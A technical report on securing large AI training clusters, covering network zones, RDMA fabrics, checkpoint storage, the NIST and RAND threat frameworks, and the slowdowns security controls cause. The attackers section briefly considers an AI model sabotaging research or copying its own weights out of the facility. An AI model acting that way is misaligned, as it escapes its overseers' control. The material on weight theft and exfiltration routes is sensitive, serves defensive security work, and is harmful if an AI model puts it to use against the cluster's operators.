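# Network segmentation and storage protection for large-scale AI training clusters

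## How a training cluster is wired and what needs protection

An AI training cluster is a group of computers that work together, often for weeks or months, to produce one AI model. Most of the arithmetic runs on accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Training adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A large model's weights do not fit in one accelerator's memory, and one accelerator would take too long to do the arithmetic, so operators spread the work over thousands of them. Very fast networks connect the accelerators, and shared storage holds the training data and saved copies of the model.

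Securing the networks and storage means deciding which machines may communicate, encrypting some of the links, controlling who can read or change stored files, and limiting what data can leave the cluster. Most of these measures slow training somewhat, and each covers only some of the wires. Which ones are worth using depends on what each wire carries.

### The reference cluster

A hypothetical cluster illustrates the scale. It has 2,048 servers with eight accelerators each, for a total of 16,384 accelerators. Each accelerator has its own network card, which can send 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 50 gigabytes (GB) per second. Together, the cards can send about 6.55 petabits, or 819 terabytes (TB), per second.

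The cluster trains a model with one trillion weights, also called parameters. At 2 bytes each, the weights take up 2 TB, which a single network card running at full speed could send in 40 seconds.

### One training step

A training job starts on the front-end network, the ordinary data-centre network that carries logins, scheduling, logs and outside traffic. An engineer submits the training code there, and a scheduler picks the servers and launches it on each one.

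The servers then read a batch of training data from shared storage. This traffic uses the storage network, which some operators build separately and others run over the front-end network. Text batches are small. Software has already split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaced each token with a number. At 4 bytes per token, a batch of 16 million tokens is 64 megabytes (MB). Video and audio take up far more space. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that operators often keep such raw material in object storage, which is cheap and scales to very large volumes.

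Next the model processes the batch, layer by layer. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces how this computation turns into network traffic. The size of the intermediate results, or activations, is the number of sequences in the batch, times the tokens per sequence, times the values the model holds for each token, times the bytes per value. For one sequence of 8,192 tokens and a model that holds 25,600 values per token (plausible for a trillion parameters), that is about 419 MB at 2 bytes per value. If the eight accelerators in a server divide each layer among themselves, they have to exchange results of roughly this size several times per layer. These exchanges use the scale-up link, the very fast connection between accelerators in one server or rack, such as Nvidia's NVLink.

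Other activations have to travel between servers because the model's layers do not all fit in one. They cross the training fabric, a dedicated network that lets accelerators in different servers exchange data during training. The fabric usually uses InfiniBand or high-speed Ethernet. Both support remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's operating system.

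The training fabric is busiest after the model has processed its batch. The accelerators then work backwards through the layers and compute a gradient for every parameter, a number that indicates how to change that parameter to reduce the model's error. At 2 bytes per gradient, a full set takes up another 2 TB. Avesani and colleagues stress that this figure is the size of the payload, not the amount of traffic, which depends on how the operator has divided the work.

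Suppose the cluster holds 128 copies of the model, each spread over 128 accelerators in 16 servers. Each copy processes different text and so computes different gradients, which the copies must add up before any of them can update its weights. Each accelerator holds 1/128 of the model, with 15.6 GB of gradients. In one common method, the 128 accelerators that hold the same slice form a ring and cut the slice into 128 pieces. Each accelerator passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own gradients and passes the sum on. After 127 rounds, each piece is fully summed on one accelerator, and another 127 rounds distribute the sums to the rest of the ring. Each accelerator sends almost twice its slice, about 31 GB, so the whole cluster sends about 508 TB in a single training step that processes 64 MB of text. Engineers can reduce part of this traffic or overlap it with computation, but it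 is typical for the traffic to be this much larger than the text.

This summing is an all-reduce, one of several collective operations in which many accelerators exchange data. Others gather scattered pieces onto every accelerator or send a different piece to each. A collective operation finishes only when its slowest participant does, so a delay on one link, including one caused by a security control, can hold up thousands of accelerators.

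After the gradients are summed, each accelerator updates its own part of the weights, and the next step begins. From time to time, the servers write a checkpoint to storage so that training can resume after a failure. A checkpoint contains a copy of the weights and the working data of the optimizer, the procedure that updates them. In a common set-up, the optimizer keeps two running averages for each parameter and a more precise copy of the weights, because many updates are so small that they would be lost when rounded to a 2-byte number.

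| Part of the checkpoint | Bytes per parameter | Size for one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of the weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Precise copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of the gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Running average of the squared gradient | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 14 | 14 TB |

The table omits gradients because the next step computes them afresh. The 14 bytes are a convention. Some teams drop the working copy, which they can rebuild from the precise one, and some store the averages at lower precision. If all 2,048 servers write an equal share, each sends about 6.8 GB over the storage network.

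The cluster also has a management network, which administrators use to turn servers and switches on and off, configure them and update them. It connects to the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate processor on each server's main board that works independently of the operating system. A BMC can restart the server, replace its firmware (the built-in software that runs beneath the operating system) and control what it boots.

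### Assets and harms

The weights attract most of the attention because, as the research organisation RAND (2024) explains in *Securing AI Model Weights*, they condense the computing power, data and engineering that went into training. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, none of which a thief has to pay. Running a stolen model requires only its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to generate text, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The developer's safeguards offer little protection after a theft. As *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out, many of them are in the weights themselves, so an adversary could remove them and redistribute an unrestricted version.

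Checkpoints need the same protection as the finished weights, and arguably more. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank survey of existing standards, describes them as both the recovery mechanism for a long run and a portable copy of the model. A full checkpoint also contains the optimizer state, which a thief could use to resume training where the owner left off. Clusters save checkpoints repeatedly, so there are usually several that could be stolen.

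Datasets are expensive to collect, and some contain personal or licensed material. The code matters because it records how the developer trains its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, another RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), observes that such know-how is spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and can leak through very narrow channels. An operator can hope to notice or throttle a 2 TB transfer, but a file with the important parts of a training method may be no larger than a photograph. Credentials, the passwords and keys that people and programs use to identify themselves, are smaller still and give access to everything else.

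The last asset is the training run itself, which includes the cluster's time and the correctness of the result. The main threats to it are tampering and disruption rather than theft. An attacker could poison the training data, alter a checkpoint before the cluster reloads it, or change gradients in transit. Such tampering may be hard to tell from an accident, since faulty chips also produce wrong results without an error message, which Guo and Tomlinson list as silent data corruption. Disruption is easier to notice but can take very little effort to cause. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware at this density fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can halt a run of several weeks. An attacker can keep 16,384 accelerators idle by imitating such a failure.

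### The attackers

An outsider has to get in through the front-end network, a stolen password or a compromised supplier, whereas another tenant already has access to the cluster. A tenant is a customer, team or project whose jobs the operator must keep separate from others on the same cluster. Tenants may share switches, storage and sometimes a single accelerator, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that data can remain in an accelerator's memory after one tenant's job ends and the next begins. Some clusters for the largest models have one owner and one user, so the only tenants to separate are internal teams, and separating them is less pressing.

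Insiders are employees, contractors and administrators who misuse the access their work requires. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from government, the security industry and AI companies. They disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that insiders are a significant one. States can combine all of these routes. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the most serious case as an operation comparable to 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and access their government has built up over decades.

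The newest entry is AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. Developers increasingly let them write code and run experiments on the cluster. Guo and Tomlinson count them among the insiders because they act autonomously. Thiergart and colleagues also consider a model that tries to sabotage research or copy its own weights outside the facility. They argue that defences against states would largely work against such a model too, and their first version contains no measures specific to it. The argument is reasonable for network boundaries and encrypted links, which work the same way whoever the attacker is. It is weaker for controls that depend on vetting people or on a second employee's approval, because nobody can run a background check on a model, and it may give the approving employee large volumes of work to review.

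### NIST's draft threat list

The most detailed official account of these threats is the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which NIST released on 27 July 2026 as Special Publication 800-239. It compares AI data centres with scientific supercomputers, for which NIST already has security guidance, and sets out fourteen groups of threats and challenges.

Several of the threats concern the networks. Training across several data centres exposes the connections between them, where an attacker could intercept traffic or pose as one site to the other. The draft attributes this to the use of public infrastructure, although Microsoft, its example, links its sites by dedicated optical fibre. Dedicated fibre narrows the threat but doesn't remove it, because the fibre still runs through miles of unguarded ground. Inside a site, attackers could intercept training data or manipulate weights by exploiting the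 software that creates virtual networks and schedules jobs. Tenants could leak data to one another or slow each other down by hogging shared resources. Some of the strongest warnings concern the management network, where researchers have found BMC flaws that leak credentials, allow full remote access and let an attacker move from the controller into the server itself. Malicious firmware, including that of network cards and storage controllers, can survive reinstalling the operating system and even replacing the disks.

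Guo and Tomlinson name data exfiltration (unauthorised copying to the outside), model theft and data poisoning as the major threats to storage. They also list the difficulty of tracking where data came from and who has used it, and the risks of importing third-party datasets and pretrained models. An attacker can also delay data that a model needs in real time, such as live financial transactions used for training. The remaining groups cover scale, regulation, malicious prompts, supply chains, insiders, AI-assisted attacks and flaws in the accelerators.

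The list is broad but does not rank its threats by likelihood or damage, and the recommendations that follow it come with no estimate of how much they would slow training. More surprisingly, none of the draft's fourteen groups is devoted to RDMA and the training fabric, even though the draft describes them as essential to performance and the fabric carries more data than any other network in the cluster.

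NIST took comments on Guo and Tomlinson's draft until 25 September 2026. The draft's publication history lists only the July version, and NIST appears not to have published a revised or final version by early December. Private companies don't have to follow the draft, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), advises clients to take it seriously because earlier NIST guidance later became part of federal procurement rules.

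### RAND's security levels and the SL5 standard

Operators need to know how much protection is enough, as well as which threats they face. To address this, RAND sorted attacking operations into five classes by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each as the protection a system needs to thwart that class.

| Level | What the system can likely thwart | Who that includes |
|---|---|---|
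| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Most professional opportunistic efforts | Skilled individuals, and capable groups for whom the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Leading criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies that can mount over 100 such operations a year |
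| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Operations that even the most advanced states undertake infrequently |

RAND gives each level a benchmark, which lists the measures it estimates to be the minimum. Each benchmark includes the measures from the levels below it. SL2 requires that the weights stay on servers rather than laptops and are never sent over unencrypted channels. SL3 adds dedicated devices for the weights and restricts authorised staff to software interfaces that make copying difficult. SL4 isolates the storage that holds the weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it.

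The benchmarks rest on expert judgement, and RAND does not present them as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones, so the top two levels are the least certain. The levels cover only the theft of weights, not tampering or disruption, so a cluster at SL4 could still lose a month of work to a poisoned dataset. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since renamed the original scale "weight security levels" and added a parallel scale for algorithmic know-how. A company might reasonably aim for level 4 on one scale and level 2 on the other.

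The SL5 standard tries to work out what a company would have to build to meet RAND's highest security level. Members of the SL5 Task Force wrote it, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the group as a project inside a non-profit organisation. The standard is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, dated March 2026 and posted to a public preprint archive in May. It has no legal force. The acknowledgements list security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with the caveat that this does not necessarily mean endorsement.

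Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as a set of additions to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls. They concentrated on measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chip features, so that AI companies could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 if they chose to. They left many other necessary controls for later versions. The central idea is a network with no outside connections that contains one or more weight enclaves, which are small isolated areas where unencrypted model weights may be used. An enclave must fit inside a single facility. They don't settle whether training across several sites could continue under that rule, and they ask for help with the question. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier training run can operate under the standard, so for now it is most useful as a description of what the strictest serious proposal would require.

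### Why enterprise methods fit poorly

Companies usually protect office networks with firewalls or similar devices at the network's edge and at a few points inside it. These devices inspect passing traffic and block whatever looks wrong. Software on each computer also checks for suspicious connections. This works in offices because much of the important traffic crosses the edge and the volumes are modest.

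Most traffic in a training cluster runs between accelerators and never gets near the edge. The Foundation for American Innovation identifies this as a main reason why conventional segmentation and inspection lose much of their value. Speed is another obstacle, since reading everything the reference cluster's cards can send would take more than 6,500 inspection devices that each handled a terabit per second. Each device would add delay to collective operations, in which all participants wait for the slowest. Inspection would also reveal little, because gradients are long runs of numbers, and malicious ones look no different on the surface from legitimate ones.

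RDMA removes the remaining place to monitor traffic, the operating system. Network cards move data from one machine's memory to another's, bypassing any firewall or monitoring program in the operating system. This complicates one of NIST's recommendations, in which Guo and Tomlinson advise operators to adopt zero trust, an approach that treats every request as a potential threat and verifies it. They do not explain how to apply it to transfers that the operating system never handles.

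Operators can't disconnect a suspicious server as freely as they would one employee's office computer, because doing so during a training run may stop the whole job. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that the value of the lost computing time complicates any decision to contain an attack.

The think tank recommends keeping the existing standards as a base and writing additions for the parts of a cluster they don't describe. The management network and checkpoint storage would be among the most heavily guarded. On the training fabric, enforcement has to move to places that don't require reading every packet: the switches that determine which ports can reach each other, the network cards that grant access to memory, and the few gateways through which data can leave.

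## How a security control slows a training run

A security control can lengthen each training step, lengthen the pauses in which the cluster saves checkpoints, or make the job stop more often and restart more slowly. Two numbers capture these effects. One is the step time, not counting checkpoint pauses. The other is goodput, the share of the cluster's time that produces lasting training progress after stalls, failures and repeated work. Together they give the length of a run:

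training time = number of steps × step time ÷ goodput

If a control makes each step 2% longer and lowers goodput from 96% to 95%, training takes 3.1% longer, which adds 2.8 days to a 90-day run. On the reference cluster's 16,384 accelerators, that is about 1.1 million accelerator-hours.

### Step time and bandwidth

Accelerators can compute and communicate at the same time. While they are still working out the gradients for the early layers of the model, for example, their network cards can already be summing those for the later layers. Only the communication that does not overlap with computation makes a step longer. *MegaScale-MoE* (2025), a paper on training in production, calls this exposed communication. So

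step time = computation + exposed communication

If a step needs 8 seconds of computation and 4 seconds of communication, and 2 of those 4 seconds overlap with computation, the step takes 10 seconds.

The time for the largest exchange, the summing of gradients, follows from the ring method. Let N be the number of accelerators in the ring, S the size in bytes of the gradients that each one holds, and B the number of bytes per second that each can send. Each accelerator sends 2(N−1)/N × S bytes in total, as Avesani and colleagues show, so the all-reduce takes at least

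2(N−1)/N × S/B

In the reference cluster, N is 128, S is 15.6 GB and B is 50 GB per second, which gives 0.62 seconds. Adding accelerators to the ring barely changes this, because (N−1)/N is already close to 1.

Training software often runs the two halves of the all-reduce separately, as reduce-scatter and all-gather. *NIXT* (2026) recorded the traffic of a 340-billion-parameter model on 2,048 accelerators and found that these two operations moved 99.7% of the bytes. About 70% of all bytes travelled only through network cards, and nearly all the rest stayed on NVLink.

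Suppose a control reduces bandwidth by 5%. Communication in the 10-second step grows from 4 seconds to 4/0.95, or 4.21 seconds. If the overlap stays at 2 seconds, the step takes 10.21 seconds, about 2% longer. The slowdown could be nearer 1% if the overlapping transfers can run longer without delaying anything else.

The slowdown is larger when communication fills more of the step. With 4 seconds of computation, 8 of communication and the same overlap, the step still takes 10 seconds, but losing 5% of the bandwidth lengthens it by 4.2%. The slowdown reaches its maximum of 5.3% when communication lasts for the entire step. Losing the overlap is much worse. If a control prevented 8 seconds of computation and 4 of communication from overlapping, the step would take 12 seconds instead of 10. Encryption might have part of this effect if it ran on the accelerators' processors and competed with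 training for them.

The measured share of a training step spent on communication varies widely between jobs. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) examined five production jobs training large language models (LLMs) on 384 to 1,664 accelerators. Communication took up to 20% of the step in one job and up to 55% in another. The share can be high in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks (experts) and therefore shuffle tokens between accelerators in every mixture-of-experts layer. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), this shuffling typically takes 20–60% of training time before engineers optimise it. For one large model, it took around 20% when the experts shared a rack connected by NVLink, and 40–60% when the traffic had to cross between servers. Tuning can change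 these shares, so the slowdown a control causes in an untuned job may not hold for the tuned one. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), which covers another such model, reports that overlap cut the shuffling from 30% of total communication time to 5%.

Experiments that change the bandwidth directly are more useful for judging a control. *TRANSIT* (2026) compared training with 400 Gb/s and 100 Gb/s network cards. With the slower cards, one job on 24 accelerators took 1.5 times as long and another on 16 took 2.4 times as long. Under the step-time model, communication therefore took up about 17% of the first job's step and 47% of the second's at 400 Gb/s. A 5% loss of bandwidth would then lengthen the steps by roughly 0.9% and 2.5%, respectively.

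*Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (Bonato, Rastegari et al., 2026) recorded real runs of larger jobs and calculated how long they would take on other networks. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 accelerators, doubling the bandwidth from 100 to 200 Gb/s roughly halved the step time, so losing 5% of the bandwidth in that range would lengthen each step by close to 5%. Above 800 Gb/s, extra bandwidth made little difference. Bandwidth had almost no effect on a run of xAI's Grok on 4,096 accelerators, because computation took up most of the time. An operator with spare bandwidth can therefore give some of it up to security with almost no slowdown, but has to know which kind of job the cluster will run.

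### Latency and small messages

Bandwidth is only part of the time a message takes. There is also latency, the delay before the first byte arrives, which is the same for a short message as for a long one. Ignoring some smaller overheads, a message of m bytes takes

latency + m/B

On a network with a latency of 4 microseconds and 50 GB/s of bandwidth, a control that adds 2 microseconds to every message increases the time to send a 10-kilobyte message by almost half, from 4.2 to 6.2 microseconds. In the reference cluster's gradient exchange, each piece is 122 MB and takes 2.4 milliseconds to send, so the same 2 microseconds add less than 0.1%.

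The slowdown also depends on the number of rounds. The ring's 254 rounds take place one after another, however little data there is to sum. For small amounts, software may instead use a tree, in which sums travel up through pairs of accelerators and the result travels back down. Avesani and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2 log₂ N rounds for N accelerators, or 14 for 128. To sum 1 MB, the ring would take about 1.06 milliseconds and the tree 0.34. The extra 2 microseconds per round would add 48% to the ring's time and 8% to the tree's.

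Larger jobs are more sensitive to latency because their exchanges pass through more accelerators in sequence. When Bonato and colleagues raised the latency in their model from 4 microseconds to 1 millisecond, the Grok step grew by less than 0.3% on 16 accelerators, but from about 11 seconds to 31 on 4,096. A millisecond is far more than most controls inside a building would add. Latencies of 1 to 50 microseconds, the range typical of specialised training networks, had a negligible effect on both training jobs. The calculation leaves out congestion and retransmission, so latency could slow training more on a busy network.

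Operators already arrange jobs around latency. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta cluster that spans several buildings. Compared with latency within a rack, latency is 7 times higher between racks in the same network zone, 15 times higher between zones and 30 times higher between buildings. Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one zone or building, and only the gradient exchange between copies travels further. That exchange tolerates delay fairly well, so a control that adds a few microseconds slows training less on the links between buildings than on the links within a copy.

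### One slow server delays the rest

A collective operation waits for its last participant, so the slowest server in each step sets the pace of the whole job. Suppose a security program on every server pauses training for one second in one step out of a thousand, at random. With 10-second steps, a test on a single server would show training taking 0.01% longer. But across 2,048 servers, the chance that at least one pauses in a given step is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁴⁸, or 87%. Most steps would take a second longer, and the job would take nearly 9% longer. If all the servers paused in the same steps, the job would take only 0.01% longer.

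Such delays are common even without security software. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, examined 3,079 jobs that ran at ByteDance in early 2024. They simulated how long each job would have taken if all its workers had kept pace. Slow workers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of the accelerator time. Most of the delay came from computation, often because the software had divided the work unevenly. Another common cause was garbage collection, which pauses a program to free unused memory and causes a delay much like that from the security program in the example. Faulty servers were seldom the main cause, but when they were, jobs took about three times as long as they should have. The network contributed little, but ByteDance had given it ample spare capacity, and it might cause more delay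 in a cluster with less.

Bonato and colleagues also modelled irregular delays and found smaller slowdowns. When 1% of messages took 250 microseconds instead of 5, the Grok job slowed by no more than 1%. When 10% did, it slowed by 5%. Their calculation takes a weighted average of a run with only fast messages and a run with only slow ones. It therefore misses cases where a single late message holds up the rest of the cluster, and probably understates the slowdown.

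A link that slows down without failing is particularly harmful because nothing forces anyone to fix it. *MCCL* (2026) warns that this kind of fault can persist for thousands of steps. A security control with the wrong settings on one server would have the same effect. Finding that server takes some care because it arrives last at collective operations, when the others are already waiting, and so spends the least time in them. Salpekar and colleagues locate it by looking for accelerators with unusually low total communication time.

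### How often to save a checkpoint

Checkpoints cost time whether or not anything goes wrong. Let C be the time that training pauses to write one, M the mean time between failures and τ the interval between checkpoints. The pauses take up a fraction C/τ of the run. A failure happens, on average, halfway between two checkpoints, so the cluster has to repeat τ/2 of work once every M, a fraction τ/(2M). The total loss is

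C/τ + τ/(2M)

Saving less often shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Their sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to τ is zero, −C/τ² + 1/(2M) = 0, which gives τ = √(2CM). At this interval the two terms are equal and add up to √(2C/M).

The rule comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974). *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation like the one above. The rule works well when C is much shorter than M and the operator notices failures promptly. If an error goes unnoticed for longer than τ, the latest checkpoint may already contain it, so Saxena and colleagues recommend keeping more than one checkpoint. The same advice applies to tampering, which may take much longer to discover.

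Writing the reference cluster's 14 TB checkpoint at 2 TB per second takes 7 seconds. With a failure every 3 hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about six and a half minutes, and the loss is 3.6%. The loss grows with the square root of the write time, so if encryption or checking made each write 10% slower, the loss would rise to 3.8%, and if it doubled the write time, to 5.1%.

Asynchronous checkpoints reduce the loss further. The accelerators copy their state to the server's ordinary memory and return to training while the server writes the copy to storage. As Saxena and colleagues point out, only the time that holds up training counts as C. If copying takes half a second, the best interval in the example drops to 104 seconds and the loss to about 1%. A control that slows the background write then adds very little to the loss, as long as each write finishes before the next begins.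 Background writes still compete with training for some resources, and *FFTrainer* (2025) cautions that frequent checkpoints can significantly slow training even when asynchronous. It also notes that a storage network slower than the training fabric can become the bottleneck.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares ordinary checkpoints with ByteDance's own system on 16,384 accelerators, saving after every training step. Ordinary checkpoints stopped training for 13 seconds each time and reduced its efficiency to 43% of the level without checkpoints. ByteDance's system stopped training for 0.02 seconds each time and kept efficiency at 99% of that level. It does this partly by using idle network capacity and keeping backup copies on other servers, so operators who adopt this approach have more copies of the weights to protect.

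Teams don't always use the best checkpoint interval for long runs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analysed a 2025 run on a cluster of 504 accelerators, with 56 hours between failures and pauses of 18 to 32 seconds per checkpoint. For most of the run, the team saved every 134 minutes, although the best interval under the formula was 45 minutes, and checkpoints and repeated work took up 2.2% of the time. In a later phase, an interval much closer to the optimum reduced this to 1.8%. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes a trillion-parameter model whose developers derived the same formula and then saved every 48 minutes. That interval would be best if, for example, each checkpoint paused training for one minute and a failure occurred every 19 hours.

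### Failures and goodput in large runs

The example's figure of three hours between failures comes from Meta's training of Llama 3, which is now somewhat old. *MoFa* (2025) reports that 16,384 accelerators had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days. Newer hardware and operating practices may reduce failures. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day in a job on about 32,000 accelerators. At that rate, the reference cluster would stop about every five hours, and the checkpoint loss would fall from 3.6% to 2.8%.

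Companies usually publish goodput as "effective training time", the share of elapsed time that a job spends on productive training. Meta's 32,000-accelerator job achieved 95–97%. Wan and colleagues report up to 97% for a three-month job on 9,600 accelerators. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024) estimated about 90% for jobs on 2,048 to 4,096 accelerators in shared research clusters, assuming well-chosen checkpoint intervals. A control that made every step 5% longer would not lower any of these figures, because a slow step still counts as productive.

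The largest clusters fail so often that restart time becomes the main concern. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators has a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart took up to 10 minutes, which could leave only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for training. Their method restarts only the affected copy of the model while the others continue training. This cut the interruption to 3 minutes and raised effective training time to 80%.

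Controls that act at start-up, such as checking a server's software or authenticating each connection, lengthen every restart. Opening the connections alone took 17 seconds on 16,000 accelerators and about 200 seconds on 98,000. An extra minute per restart takes up about 0.6% of the run's time if failures come every three hours, but 5.6% if they come every 18 minutes. Controls can also cause failures, for instance when a certificate expires. In the reference cluster, one extra stop a day with a 10-minute restart would take up around 0.9% of the time, including the repeated work.

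### Testing a control fairly

The basic test is to run the same job with the control on and off and compare whole-step times, keeping the scale, model, batch size, software and servers the same. A test of link speed alone can't show how much of the extra communication time will overlap with computation, or whether one server will delay the others. A small trial is also unreliable, since the millisecond of latency that nearly tripled the Grok step on 4,096 accelerators had almost no effect on 16.

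Testers should leave the first step after a start out of the comparison, because in Meta's cluster it can take several minutes, compared with about 20 seconds for a normal step. They should report the slowest steps as well as the median, and switch the control on and off several times, because conditions in a shared cluster change over time. If step times vary randomly by 3%, a hundred steps with each setting are enough to measure a 2% difference reasonably well, but they won't correct for a run that happened to get a bad cable.

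The delay from checkpoints needs to be measured separately. *Leto* (2026) measures how much longer a training step takes when it saves a checkpoint, which is the pause that training experiences. Waiting for natural failures would take too long to measure restarts, so *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2026) ran pairs of jobs for 10 to 12 hours and caused the same number of failures in both. It recorded the time each job spent on start-up, training, checkpoints and recovery, and did not count repeated work as progress. The jobs used up to 2,000 accelerators, so repeating every pair many times was too expensive, and small differences between two jobs may be due to chance. *FailBench* (2026) controls the failures more closely by applying the same schedule of faults to every method it compares.

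A test of a security control should also run long enough to include the control's infrequent tasks, such as renewing encryption keys or scanning a server's files. A test that covers only ten minutes of steady training could miss both.

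## Dividing the cluster into zones and guarding the management network

Accelerators exchange gradients and activations only with one another, so the heaviest traffic of a training run can stay inside one group of servers. Operators can put strict boundaries around that group with almost no effect on step time. They divide the cluster into zones, each with one function and one set of security rules, and list the connections allowed between zones. Switches and firewalls block all other connections between them.

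The usual way to divide a cluster comes from scientific supercomputers. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024; NIST Special Publication 800-223) divides a supercomputer into four zones: access, management, computing and data storage. Guo and Tomlinson adapted these zones to AI data centres in their 2026 draft.

### The four zones

Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. It contains login hosts, where users type commands and submit jobs, and data transfer nodes, which move large files in and out. Outsiders try stolen passwords here first. Users are a smaller risk, but they share the login hosts. Guo and colleagues warn that one user may see another's commands or use a network port another has opened.

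The management zone contains the servers that run the rest of the cluster. These include the scheduler, the domain name system (DNS) servers that translate machines' names into addresses, and the servers that hold operating system images, settings and logs. Ordinary users have no reason to log in to any of them.

The computing zone holds the servers with accelerators, the scale-up links and the training fabric. The data storage zone holds datasets and checkpoints. The boundary between them is weaker than it appears, because in most supercomputer file systems the operating system of the server that opens a file determines who may read it. Anyone with full control of a computing server may therefore also control the stored data.

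AI data centres put most of the extra load on the access zone. A site that also serves finished models to customers needs an AI gateway, which receives their requests, passes them to the right servers and records the answers. Guo and Tomlinson note that the gateway may also sit in the computing zone, for instance to serve AI agents that run there. Those agents' requests never pass through the access zone, so the gateway has to check them itself. A cluster that only trains models needs no gateway. An operator who both trains and serves models can avoid a good deal of risk by serving customers from separate machines with no route to the training servers.

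The other zones change less. The storage zone relies more on object storage, which offers little beyond storing and retrieving whole objects. The management zone does more monitoring, often through a security operations centre, a team that watches for signs of attack.

Zones are groups of machines, and they do not match one to one with the networks that connect those machines. For example, the scheduler belongs to the management zone but receives job submissions over the front-end network. The BMCs, the controllers on each server's main board, are physically inside the computing and storage zones but should be reachable only over the management network.

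### Which connections to allow

The functions of the zones determine most of the connections they need. For a training cluster, a reasonable set would be:

| Zones | Connections needed | Who starts them | What to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and management | Job submissions; administrators' sessions | Login hosts; administrators, by a separate route | User logins to management servers; any route from login hosts to BMCs or switch controls |
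| Access and computing | Debugging sessions on a user's own job | Users, once the scheduler has assigned them servers | Logins to other servers; connections from jobs to the internet |
| Access and data storage | Uploads, downloads and ordinary file access | Transfer nodes and login hosts | User logins to storage servers; outside machines that try to open the file system directly |
| Management and computing | System images, settings and job launches; logs, time and name lookups | Management servers for control; computing servers for basic services | Connections from jobs to administrative interfaces |
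| Management and data storage | Settings, updates and monitoring; logs | Management servers for control; storage servers for logs | Logins from storage servers to management servers |
| Computing and data storage | Dataset reads and checkpoint writes | Computing servers | Logins in either direction; changes to finished datasets |

Separate switches are the most reliable way to enforce such a table. A cheaper option is a virtual local area network (VLAN), in which a switch labels traffic and forwards it only to ports with the same label. The switch checks traffic between VLANs against an access control list, accepting or discarding each packet based on its addresses and port numbers. The switch's chip runs this check at full speed, so the delay is too small to matter for training.

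These lists can also filter traffic by which side starts a connection. In TCP, the protocol that carries most logins and file transfers, the first packet of a connection has a distinctive mark. If a switch discards packets with that mark going from storage to management, storage servers can reply to management servers but can't open TCP connections to them. The switch doesn't read the packets' contents, however, so it can't tell a legitimate request from a malicious one on a permitted connection.

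Access control lists suit the boundary between computing and storage better than firewalls, which inspect traffic more closely but would need too much hardware to keep up. Writing the reference cluster's 14 TB checkpoint in 7 seconds takes 16 terabits per second, enough to occupy 16 inspection devices that each handle one terabit per second. Firewalls can go where traffic is lighter.

The boundary between management and computing is the hardest to draw because a computing server needs its system image to start, and the scheduler, the clock and the log collector while it runs. Operators can split the management zone in two, so that computing servers may contact the hosts that provide basic services but not the ones that control BMCs, configure switches or build system images. Guo and colleagues describe a similar practice, in which fewer administrators have access to the configuration servers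 than to the rest of the zone.

Attackers can use even a basic service such as DNS to carry data out of a cluster. In December 2022, they planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the components of PyTorch, a widely used AI framework. The package collected files from the machines that installed it and sent them out inside DNS queries. Guo and Tomlinson list the incident among their supply-chain threats. A DNS server that answers computing servers only about names inside the cluster would have blocked that route.

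### The rules in SP 800-234

NIST wrote detailed rules for the four zones in Special Publication 800-234, which it finished in May 2026. In it, Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) adapt 60 controls from NIST's general catalogue to high-performance computing. They start from the catalogue's moderate baseline, a standard set of controls for systems whose compromise would do serious but not catastrophic harm.

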